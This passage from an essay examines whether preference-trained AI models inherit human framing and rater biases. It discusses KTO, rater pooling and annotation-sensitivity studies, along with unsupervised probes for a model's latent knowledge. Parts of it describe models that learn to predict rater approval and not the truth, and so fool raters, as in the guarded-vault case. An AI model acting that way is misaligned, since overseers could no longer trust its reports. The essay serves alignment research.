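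When people judged options separately, they sometimes valued the plainly worse one more. When each student saw only one set of dishes, students offered more for 24 intact pieces than for the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. Students who saw both sets offered more for the larger one.

Hsee and colleagues attribute this to how easily people can judge each feature without a comparison. Anyone can see that broken dishes are bad, but few people know whether 31 is a good number of dishes. A comparison makes the difficult feature easier to judge, so that feature counts for more. They tested the idea with two CD players. One had better sound, measured by a technical distortion figure that most people could not interpret, and the other held more discs. Some students also learned the range of distortion figures on the market. The table shows the average price students were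 willing to pay for each player.

| What students knew | How they judged | Better sound | More discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower distortion is better | Together | $228 | $204 |
| Lower distortion is better | One at a time | $212 | $256 |
| The range on the market as well | Together | $222 | $186 |
| The range on the market as well | One at a time | $222 | $177 |

Knowing the range eliminated the reversal. If raters of chatbot responses behave similarly, those who compare two responses should give less weight to polish and more to qualities that are hard to judge from one response alone, such as whether an explanation leaves something out. Instructions that show raters what the best and worst responses look like might have the same effect on single ratings.

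But none of this removes the gain-loss effect. The students in the disease problem saw both programs together, and the students who chose between the two statements about Linda also saw both together. A person has to see both wordings together to notice a framing effect, but a rater who compares two responses to one prompt sees only one wording, as the students in the disease problem did.

Comparison can also introduce distortions. In *On preferring A to B while also preferring B to A*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who see options together may give too much weight to a difference that hardly matters in practice, and that neither way of judging is reliable. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, report four studies in which people averaged the pieces of information about an item when judging it alone, but added them up when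 comparing two items. Adding a mildly good job to a résumé that lists an excellent one therefore makes the résumé look worse alone but better in a comparison. By the same logic, raters who compare responses might reward a few mediocre extra points that would have counted against a response rated alone.

### Pooling many raters

Developers collect judgements from many people, and pooling them removes some errors. Suppose each rater's error is the sum of a shared part, s, and a personal part that varies independently between raters, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. The average error of n raters is then s, give or take 1/√n points. With 100 raters, the personal part shrinks to about a tenth of a point, but s stays the same however many raters there are.

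Framing effects belong mostly to the shared part. The 72% and 22% in the disease problem are averages over about 150 people each, so the standard error of the first figure is 3.6 percentage points. With a hundred times as many students, it would fall to about 0.4, and the framing effect would stand out more clearly.

Pooling protects against errors that only a minority of raters make, and optimization strengthens that protection through the same mechanism that turns a 72% majority into a near-certain recommendation. Suppose 36% of raters favored the response that commits the conjunction fallacy, the rate at which graduate students trained in statistics made the error. The correct response would lead by 0.58 points. With a penalty strength of 0.25 and an evenly balanced starting model, the trained model would commit the fallacy about 9% of the time, a quarter as often as its raters. The outcome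 depends mostly on whether most raters make the error, and a developer can change that by choosing raters with the relevant training.

Rawat cautions that pooling comparisons produces a single score that depends on which raters the developer sampled and how training combined their choices, not a neutral "human preference". He also presents a proof by Ge and colleagues that the usual fitting method can rank one option above another that every rater prefers, if the reward model must compute its scores as a weighted sum of a few features. Pooling can therefore create an error that no individual rater makes, and such an error would be hard to recognize as human.

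### Thumbs-up data

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most feedback in practice comes from users rating one response at a time with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A shift that would cancel in a comparison of two responses stays in this data, because there is no second rating to subtract.

Suppose that any response to the prompt about the operation earns a thumbs-up 73% of the time under the survival wording and 27% under the death wording. Two styles of response, A and B, are equally good. If 90% of A's ratings came from the survival wording and 90% of B's from the death wording, A would get 68% thumbs-up and B 32%. A model that did not separate the two wordings would learn to write like A. Paired comparisons avoid this problem because raters always compare A and B under the same wording.

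One training method for this kind of data takes its mathematics from the same psychologists who devised the disease problem. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, which stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, built the training objective on prospect theory. For each rated response, let r be the logarithm of the ratio between its current probability and its probability under the starting model. The reference point z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from its start. Training maximizes the average of

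- λ_D · σ(β(r − z₀)) for a response with a thumbs-up
- λ_U · σ(β(z₀ − r)) for a response with a thumbs-down

where σ is the logistic function. The S-shape of σ reproduces the flattening of prospect theory's value function in both directions, so raising the probability of a good response brings less and less benefit. The weights λ_D and λ_U allow for loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

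By default, KTO sets both weights to 1, which means no loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that giving gains slightly more weight worked better on most tests. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, a model trained with equal weights scored 52.6. Halving the weight on good responses, which makes training loss-averse, cut the score to 30.5, while doubling that weight cut it to 45.3. Replacing the S-curve with a straight line cut the score to 6.1. Across models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, Rafailov and colleagues' method for paired data.

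The objective also shows exactly how a uniform shift can affect training. Let p be the share of thumbs-up that a response receives after a given prompt. With z₀ held fixed, a short calculation from the two formulas shows that training pushes the response's probability up when

p · λ_D > (1 − p) · λ_U

and down when the inequality is reversed. With equal weights the dividing line is 50%. With the loss aversion that people show for money, it would be 69%. A response that gets 73% thumbs-up under the survival wording and 27% under the death wording therefore becomes more likely after one prompt and less likely after the other, even though the wording affects all responses equally. If every rated response to the second prompt does equally badly, probability moves toward responses that nobody rated, such as a refusal to answer.

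Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding to every reward an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves paired preferences and the best model unchanged. But if the reference point stays fixed, the addition changes the values that prospect theory assigns to the responses. Paired data therefore can't determine those values.

Building loss aversion into training would not by itself make a model loss-averse in its answers. In KTO, gains and losses are changes in the probability of a text, and the weights determine how strongly approved and rejected examples affect the model. Nothing in the objective favors the program with the certain outcome when a prompt describes results as lives saved. Ethayarajh and colleagues add that a value function for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

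KTO largely ignores examples whose labels conflict very strongly with what the model has already learned. This helps filter out accidental clicks, but it can also discard rare, correct examples that are hard to learn. When raters disagree about which of two responses is better, the default version of KTO raises the probability of the majority's choice relative to the other, so it reinforces any framing effect that most raters share.

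## The case that a framing effect does not show what a model tracks

On a third view, neither a framing effect nor its absence reveals much about what a model tracks. A model's answers may shift with the wording for reasons unrelated to approval, or because the shift is reasonable. Another model may answer consistently while reporting only what some person would say.

### How far a framing effect should move the odds

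Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence as a ratio:

odds after the test = odds before × P(shift, if approval predictor) / P(shift, if goodness tracker)

A "goodness tracker" here means a model that mostly follows what is good, since no real model does so perfectly. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 80% of approval predictors and 10% of goodness trackers show the human shift in the disease problem. Seeing the shift then favors approval prediction by 8 to 1, so an examiner who was 50% confident that she had an approval predictor should now be 89% confident. If pretraining on human text produces the same shift in 60% of goodness trackers, the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1, and her confidence should rise only from 50% to 57%.

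| Invented assumption | Approval predictors that shift | Goodness trackers that shift | If the model shifts | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are the main source | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 for approval | 4.5 to 1 for goodness |
| Pretraining is also a source | 80% | 60% | 1.3 to 1 for approval | 2 to 1 for goodness |
| Training filters out most of the effect | 20% | 10% | 2 to 1 for approval | 1.1 to 1 for goodness |

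If pretraining is a common source of framing effects, a model whose answers don't shift with the framing is more informative than one whose answers do. But if training filters out most of the effect, the examiner learns almost nothing from the absence of a shift.

Testing more effects may not help. If ten effects appear independently, ten matches at 1.3 to 1 multiply to about 18 to 1. But if pretraining passes on either all ten or none, the other nine matches add nothing to the first, and the ratio stays at 1.3 to 1.

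Ordinary errors are the lesser problem, because there is no reason to expect them to go in the same direction as people's. The chess engine Leela, for example, made such errors without learning from any human games. Imitation of human text is a more serious rival explanation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways a language model can come to say false things. A model that imitates human writing may repeat people's errors even if human approval played no part in its training, and a model that learns from human ratings may make errors that the raters can't detect.

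A defender of the signature argument can reply that a model repeating a human error isn't tracking the truth on that question, wherever the error came from. This is correct, but it is a weaker conclusion than the argument was meant to establish. An examiner wants to know whether the model will also side with raters on other questions, where they are wrong for other reasons, and an error left over from pretraining provides little evidence about that.

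### Reading "200" as "at least 200"

The two wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcome only if "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that many people read it as "at least 200", and read "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure program saves 200 or more people in the gain wording and 200 or fewer in the loss wording, while the gamble saves 200 on average in both. Someone who read the problem this way would be sensible to choose the sure program in the gain wording and the gamble in the loss wording.

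Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, reports how participants interpreted the numbers in an experiment he had published a year earlier. The participants made a similar choice about 600 people in a war-torn region, then said what they had taken the number in the sure program to mean. Sixty-four percent answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who answered "at least".

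Mandel also gave other people the missing half of the sure program, either that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not be saved, or that 400 will die and 200 will not die. In this group, 59% read the numbers as exact, and the framing effect disappeared. Context can also lead people away from an exact reading. When people read that only 200 vaccines were available, 71% took "200" to mean "at most 200".

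These results fit Mandel's explanation but don't establish it. People reported their interpretation after choosing, so some may have picked the one that justified their choice. The fuller description reduces the ambiguity, but it also mentions both survivors and deaths, which weakens the contrast between gains and losses.

Adding the word "exactly" is a cleaner test because it removes the ambiguity without changing the other wording. Mandel had tried this in another experiment, with about 38 people in each group. In *Exactly*, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated it with about 98 per group and still found a strong framing effect. They also report results from their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who runs the "exactly" version in his classes every year. The table shows the share who chose the sure program.

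| Experiment | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandel, original wording | 58% | 26% | 32 points |
| Mandel, with "exactly" | 59% | 43% | 16 points |
| Simonsohn's classes, with "exactly" (250 students) | 63% | 25% | 38 points |

The drop from 32 to 16 points in Mandel's experiment was small enough to be due to chance. Mandel welcomed the replication but disputed its interpretation in a longer reply. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) agree with him that framing effects need not be irrational, but they doubt this explanation. The same reversal occurs in gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a stated loss as a minimum.

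So the "at least" reading probably explains some people's choices but not the whole effect. An examiner can also rule it out by writing "exactly" in both versions. That removes this reason for a goodness tracker to switch, but people in the larger samples still switch.

### What a choice of words reveals

Exact numbers can still carry information beyond their literal meaning, because somebody chose how to express them. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, separate two kinds of equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each implies the other. They are information equivalent only if a listener can draw the same conclusions from hearing either one. Suppose speakers are more likely to use description A when some fact C holds:

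P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

Bayes' rule then implies that C is more probable after a listener hears A than after she hears the alternative. A rational listener may respond differently to the two descriptions if C matters to her decision.

Sher and McKenzie tested whether speakers behave this way. Participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with five black sides and one white, and others had the reverse. The participants didn't know that the dice were weighted so the rarer color could come up often. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those whose die had one black side described the result by the number of black rolls, compared with 36% of those whose die had five. People tend to mention whatever is more plentiful than they expected.

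A listener can use this pattern to guess which die the speaker rolled. Suppose she starts out thinking the two equally likely. If she hears "black three times out of six", the probability that black was the rarer color rises to 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If the remaining speakers described the result by the number of white rolls, hearing "white three times out of six" lowers it to 21%. The two descriptions are logically equivalent but support opposite guesses about the die.

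Listeners do draw such conclusions. In another experiment, participants had a full cup of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour water from one to the other and then put either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Those asked for a half-empty cup more often chose the one that had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not guessed the purpose of the experiment.

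A speaker's choice of frame can also reveal their opinion. Sher and McKenzie described either a brilliant research team or a hopeless one to participants, gave both teams the same success rate, and had participants report the team's record to a supervisor. Those who read about the brilliant team were much more likely to report its record as a success rate. A manager who thinks better of a team after hearing its success rate rather than its failure rate is therefore responding to real evidence of the speaker's opinion.

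The explanation works well for descriptions of a single thing. Doctors who mention a treatment's survival rate may be hinting that it is higher than usual. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of ground beef, where "75% lean" suggests that beef is typically less lean and "25% fat" suggests that it is typically less fatty. People who rate the "lean" beef more highly could just be using this information.

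The argument that a speaker's choice of frame leaks information works less well for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave participants complete descriptions of both programs, asked which they preferred, and then had them fill in blanks to describe the programs to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure program, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. The wording of the sure program is therefore some evidence of the speaker's preference. But participants described the gamble in terms of both survival and death whichever program they preferred, whereas the original problem describes both programs in the same terms. To justify the framing effect, describing both programs as gains would have to signal a preference for the sure one. McKenzie and colleagues know of no evidence that it does, and Sher and McKenzie had earlier said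 they did not know whether leaked information matters in such problems.

Where the information explanation holds, the test cannot distinguish a model that predicts raters' approval from one that tracks whether an operation is a good idea. If raters sensibly approve of the operation more when a doctor quotes its survival rate, both models will shift. In an experiment the wording is random and carries no information, but neither people nor models are usually told that. If an examiner told the models that a coin toss decided the wording, the one that tracks whether the operation is a good idea should not shift.

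### When neither program is better

The signature argument assumes that a goodness tracker must recommend the same program under both wordings. McKenzie and colleagues deny that rational choice requires this, because a person's values may not rank every pair of options. Someone may value a hat at between $10 and $20, with no exact price at which she is indifferent to buying it.

Having no ranking of two options differs from being indifferent between them. If a person is indifferent, any slight improvement to one option will make her prefer it, so she would choose the sure program in the disease problem if it saved 201 people instead of 200. If she has no ranking, she may remain undecided even after that improvement. If she then chooses the sure program under one wording and the gamble under the other, she hasn't made an error, because neither choice is worse than the alternative.

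People who shift with the wording also don't always regret it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people confronted with their conflicting answers still wish to be consistent, but they reported no figures. McKenzie and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch in which, among people whose answers to the disease problem had shifted, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said the two versions should be treated alike. In McKenzie and colleagues' own experiment, participants answered both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. The sure program was chosen by 71% in the gain wording and 55% in the loss wording, and about a fifth of participants changed their choice.

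McKenzie and colleagues then showed participants the versions side by side and asked them to rate how reasonable it was to answer them differently, on a scale from −3 to 3. Participants whose own answers had differed gave an average rating of 1.3, and the rest gave 0.1. The ratings barely changed after participants read an argument for consistency and one against it. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension question about the arguments, and other wordings of the arguments might have persuaded more of them. If raters resemble these participants, explaining the consistency principle in a response may not be enough to make them approve of consistent advice.

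Incomplete values allow a model's choices to shift with the framing, but they don't predict the direction of the shift. They would also allow a model to choose the gamble when outcomes are described as lives saved, which is the opposite of what most people do. If a model shifts the way people do across many problems, human influence probably shaped its answers, even if no single answer is wrong. An examiner can also choose problems where one answer is worse. In Tversky and Kahneman's paired gambles, the popular combination leaves people $10 worse off than the rejected one, whether they win or lose. Similarly, incomplete values can't make it more probable that someone is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller.

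### Looking for truth inside a model

A model that passes every framing test may still fail to track what is true. The best evidence comes from attempts to find truth inside a language model by its logical consistency. As a model reads a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in these numbers that behaves as truth should, without telling their method which answers were correct. It has four steps:

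1. Write each yes-no question twice, for example "Are cats mammals?" followed by "Yes" and then by "No".
2. Record the activations for both texts, and subtract the average for all "Yes" texts or all "No" texts, so that the last word alone no longer separates them.
3. Use a simple formula, called a probe, to turn each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. Call the two probabilities p⁺ and p⁻.
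4. Adjust the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" add up to one. The second term penalizes a probe that gives 50% to everything, which would be consistent but useless. It is small only when the probe gives at least one of the two answers a probability near zero.

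Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that neither label was favored, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This did not affect most of the models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA did not fall (82.1% before and 83.8% after), so the activations still contained information about the right answers when the model's output was wrong.

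Collin Burns, the lead researcher, did not claim that the method could distinguish what a model takes to be true from what a human would say. Both should pass the same consistency test. He guessed that the language models of 2022 might represent only what a human would say, and that far more capable models would represent both. For models that represent both, he suggested that researchers could collect all the patterns that behave like truth and separate them with questions that only the model can answer. On those questions, the pattern for what a human would say should give a probability near 50%, while the pattern for the model's own view should give a confident answer.

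This would work for questions where people know that they don't know the answer, but not for the guarded vault, where a person looking at the thief's photograph is confident that the diamond is safe. It would also fail on the Linda problem, which most people answer wrongly without finding it difficult. In both cases the two patterns would give confident and opposite answers, so you could not tell from their confidence which was the human's.

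### A probe that reports Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, went further and proved that the consistency condition does not single out truth at all. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as containing an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The quantity that the method minimizes becomes

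(h − (1 − (1 − h)))² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The lowest possible loss is zero, so a probe for even numbers of letters does as well as a perfect probe for truth. A second proof covers probes whose probabilities are not all 0 or 1. Any such probe can be changed to give any list of answers by replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on each question where the probe disagrees with the list. The loss stays the same, provided the confidence term treats true and false symmetrically.

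The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that a simple probe can compute every such property from a model's activations or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They compared Burns's method with two standard techniques that look for the largest differences in the activations and have no consistency requirement.

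In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested whether probes could classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%) for all three techniques. The probes trained with Burns's method differed only in their random starting values, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

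A more realistic version introduced a character named Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies. In each prompt, Alice thought the review was either positive or negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and were mostly unaffected by the review. In a model with instruction tuning, the pattern was equally clear only when Alice stated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes could be detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end of the prompt, rather than representing Alice's beliefs.

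That explanation is harder to apply to their third experiment, in which Alice never stated her opinion of the text in question. She sorted texts by topic correctly, except that she always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes trained with Burns's method gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The two standard techniques mostly gave the correct answer throughout.

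This experiment comes closest to approval prediction. The probes satisfied the consistency rule, but their outputs matched a person's mistaken judgement instead of the facts. The experiment still addresses the question about raters only indirectly, because the experimenters supplied the opinion in the prompt and the probes used a model's activations rather than its answers.

The probes were also sensitive to wording. An instruction to interpret each question literally raised their accuracy on Chinchilla for questions that invite common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such an instruction should not affect a method that detects what a model knows.

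Burns's plan to separate the candidates depends on there being few of them, though he thought even a thousand might be manageable. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Later work has accepted at least part of their criticism. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes Burns's method as removing the most prominent difference between the "Yes" and "No" texts, and grants that the next most prominent difference need not be knowledge.

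Requiring a probe to satisfy more consistency rules would rule out more of the things it might be tracking, and human errors could help with this. Suppose a person gives "bank teller" a probability of 30% and "feminist bank teller" 40%, and gives their negations 70% and 60%. She passes the test that Burns and colleagues used, because each statement and its negation add up to 100%. But she breaks the conjunction rule, because she rates "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller". A probe that tracked her opinions would break it too, so adding that rule would exclude the probe. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that extra rules would be enough, since a model can also represent the beliefs of people whose opinions are consistent. A guard with perfectly consistent beliefs would pass every framing test and still wrongly report that the diamond is in the vault.

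## Whether raters' labels contain framing and order effects

A model can't inherit an effect from its raters if their labels don't contain it. Few researchers have repeated the classic framing experiments with people who label data for AI systems. The studies that come closest changed the wording in three different places:

- **The user's prompt.** A rater judges responses to "How risky is this operation?" or to "How safe is this operation?"
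- **The rater's instructions.** The prompt and response stay the same, but the question, the rating scale or the layout of the screen changes.
- **The response.** One response says that 200 people will live, and another says that 400 will die.

A reward model can learn that a certain wording of the prompt or the response gets more approval, but its input doesn't include the raters' instructions. If a change in those instructions makes raters harsher, a model trained on their labels may also give harsher scores, but rewording its prompts would not reveal the cause.

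### Ratings made up on the spot

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that preference training assumes raters have preferences before they are asked. They cite survey research from 1964 in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Some raters may have no opinion and answer only because the task requires it. Others may construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind, so a change of wording could change the preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have real preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality and emotional support.

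Raters also contradict themselves when the wording stays the same. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reports that raters gave inconsistent answers on more than 25% of repeated items across four language tasks. In PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One rater gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

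Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the rater had no real preference, and that in 14 she had constructed one on the spot. These are interpretations of cases they selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common either kind is. The text was identical, so none of the 44 inconsistencies can be a framing effect, but they do show how much scores can vary without any change in wording.

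### Rewording the user's prompt

The best evidence on prompt wording comes from the dataset in *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts in the dataset and judged the prompts in three of those pairs to be equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Raters | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
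|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so ordinary inconsistency could account for many of the large individual differences that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to wording. The averages are more useful for judging what a model would learn. On the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their score by over 30 points, but the changes went in both directions and the average moved by only 1.1. A model trained on these ratings would learn almost nothing about the wording. On the reactor prompts, a model could learn the 14.9-point drop.

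However, the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms", and the other asks how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. A careful reader could think the first is closer to a request for help causing an accident. To create their prompts, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Similar prompts in the dataset may therefore differ in harmfulness by design.

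In a small survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts for harm. The average shift was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for one pair (p = 0.025) but not the other. This is very little evidence. With 15 people and that p-value, the 95% confidence interval for the significant pair runs from about 15% to 185% of the measured shift. With two tests, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong about 5% of the time.

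The survey's figures are also hard to reconcile. Only about 13% of participants, or two people, changed a score by 15 points or more on equivalent prompts. An average shift of 17.7 points would require very large changes from those two, or changes just under 15 points from nearly everyone else. One of the pairs was the app question, on which the 90 raters' scores in the larger dataset moved by 1.1 points on average. The 17.7-point figure covers only the reworded prompts, although the survey also included chatbot responses with two versions of the rater's question, "How much do you like this answer?" and "How much do you prefer this response?"

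Even a reliable shift in these harm ratings might not affect preference training. The raters judged prompts, but a reward model usually learns from choices between responses. A shift that affects both responses equally cancels out. An alarming prompt might still make raters prefer a refusal to a helpful answer, but neither the dataset nor the survey includes a test of this.

### Removing inconsistent raters

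Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent raters changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater on each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

They then repeatedly drew five raters from the whole group, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with the whole group, the consistent half gave a different verdict on 17 prompts and the inconsistent half on 11. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, removing the inconsistent raters changed 11.3% of verdicts. The reported 18.6% is close to the total for both halves, 28 out of 150, so it may overstate the effect of filtering.

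The ratio also has little to do with framing, because it compares a rater's scores for different prompts on one theme. Li and colleagues chose both mild and severe prompts. A rater who carefully distinguishes between them can therefore have a high ratio, while one who condemns everything on the theme has a low one. This might partly explain why the more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but leave open whether filtering raters would improve a reward model.

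### Changing what raters see on the screen

The evidence that instructions affect labels is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned raters to different versions of the task. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions, but the layout and order of the questions varied.

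| How raters answered | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

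Kern and colleagues found that layout alone changed the share of tweets labeled as hate speech by up to 6.7 percentage points. Question order had a smaller effect. When raters answered the questions about hate speech and offensive language for one tweet before moving to the next, asking about hate speech first raised the share of hate speech labels by 1.4 points. When they answered one question for all their tweets before starting the other, each label was more common if its question came first, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired raters may have done worse on the second round.

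An earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues, which Kern and colleagues summarize, found a larger order effect. Raters labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. This 7.3-point difference is about the size of the order effect in the poll about Clinton and Gore.

Other changes to the rating task have also moved labels:

- *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (2017) found that the previous item affected raters' labels in three datasets. A poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one.
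- *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested whether a different question could bring people's choices closer to the formula a training method assumes. It did, but the effect was statistically significant only for some combinations of formula and setting.
- *Activating the Annotator* (2026) compared 60 raters in a condition designed to draw on their lived experience with 44 in a control group. The average harm rating was 3.12 in the first group and 2.78 in the second (p = 0.029).

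Kern and colleagues then tested whether the differences between labels carried over to models trained on them. They trained BERT, an early language model often used to classify text, separately on the labels from each version of the task. They measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech. For offensive language, the models trained on labels from the single screen disagreed most with the others, as the labels themselves had.

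But the models did not predict labels from their own version of the task better than labels from other versions. For hate speech, the models also agreed with one another more than the raters' majority labels did. Alpha for the majority labels was between 0.48 and 0.60. Training seems to have removed some of the differences between the sets of labels.

These models saw only the tweets, so they could not learn that the order of the questions affected the labels. Any bias they picked up from the design of the raters' screen would be a general tendency to apply a label more or less often. Testing them with the questions in a different order would reveal nothing about the order effect in their training data.

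### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Developers also choose whether raters score responses one at a time or compare them in pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both kinds of judgement on the same responses. They converted the scores into preferences, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4, and checked them against the direct comparisons. The two methods gave the same result in only 40.6% of 500 comparisons by people.

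Most of the disagreements involved a tie. In 45.0% of cases, the responses tied under one method but not the other. In 14.2% of cases, the two methods produced opposite preferences.

Determining whether the format caused the disagreements requires knowing how often raters disagree when they use the same format. Bansal and colleagues measured this for direct comparisons by checking a fourth rater against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings and rankings the same way gives 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%). Although the procedures differ slightly, the figures suggest that changing the format produced about as much disagreement as changing the rater. These totals don't show that people's preferences reverse between joint and separate evaluation, as they did with the dishes and CD players, though they may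 well do so.

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on rankings, using labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo because they had too few human labels. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses by a small language model, and human judges compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The small model won 33.9% of comparisons without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on rankings. When people instead scored responses one at a time, the improvements were nearly equal, at 5.0 points for ratings and 4.3 for rankings. The apparent advantage of training on rankings therefore depended on how the judges evaluated responses. The rating format affects raters through their instructions, which are not part of a reward model's input.

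### Giving less weight to biased choices

If some labels do contain human biases, developers could try to give them less influence. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, add a weight w to the usual formula for a rater's choice:

P(rater prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w(r₁ − r₂)))

When w is close to zero, the formula treats the choice as almost random, so the choice has little effect on the scores. Horter and colleagues set the weight separately for each comparison. A language model acting as a judge estimates D, the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the choice, and the weight is

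w = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which the weight falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls.

The estimate depends on the rater's choice. On the Linda problem, "feminist bank teller" would get a low weight, while "bank teller" would keep a high one. Discounting every answer would also throw away the correct ones.

Suppose three raters choose the biased response for every one who chooses the correct response. If every choice has the same weight, the reward model will rank the biased response first. It will rank the correct response first if each choice of that response has more than three times the weight of each choice of the biased one. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, choices with D = 0.3 get a weight of 0.88 and choices with D = 0.7 get 0.12, a ratio of more than seven to one.

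Horter and colleagues tested the method on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. They trained the language model Mistral-7B with different proportions of biased and correct labels, then measured how often it correctly answered 2,900 new questions. Before this training, it answered 42.4% of them correctly.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, all labels weighted equally | Correct answers, weighted by estimated bias |
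|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Training can also exaggerate a majority's error. In the middle row with equal weights, only 75% of the labels favored the biased response, but the trained model almost never gave the correct one.

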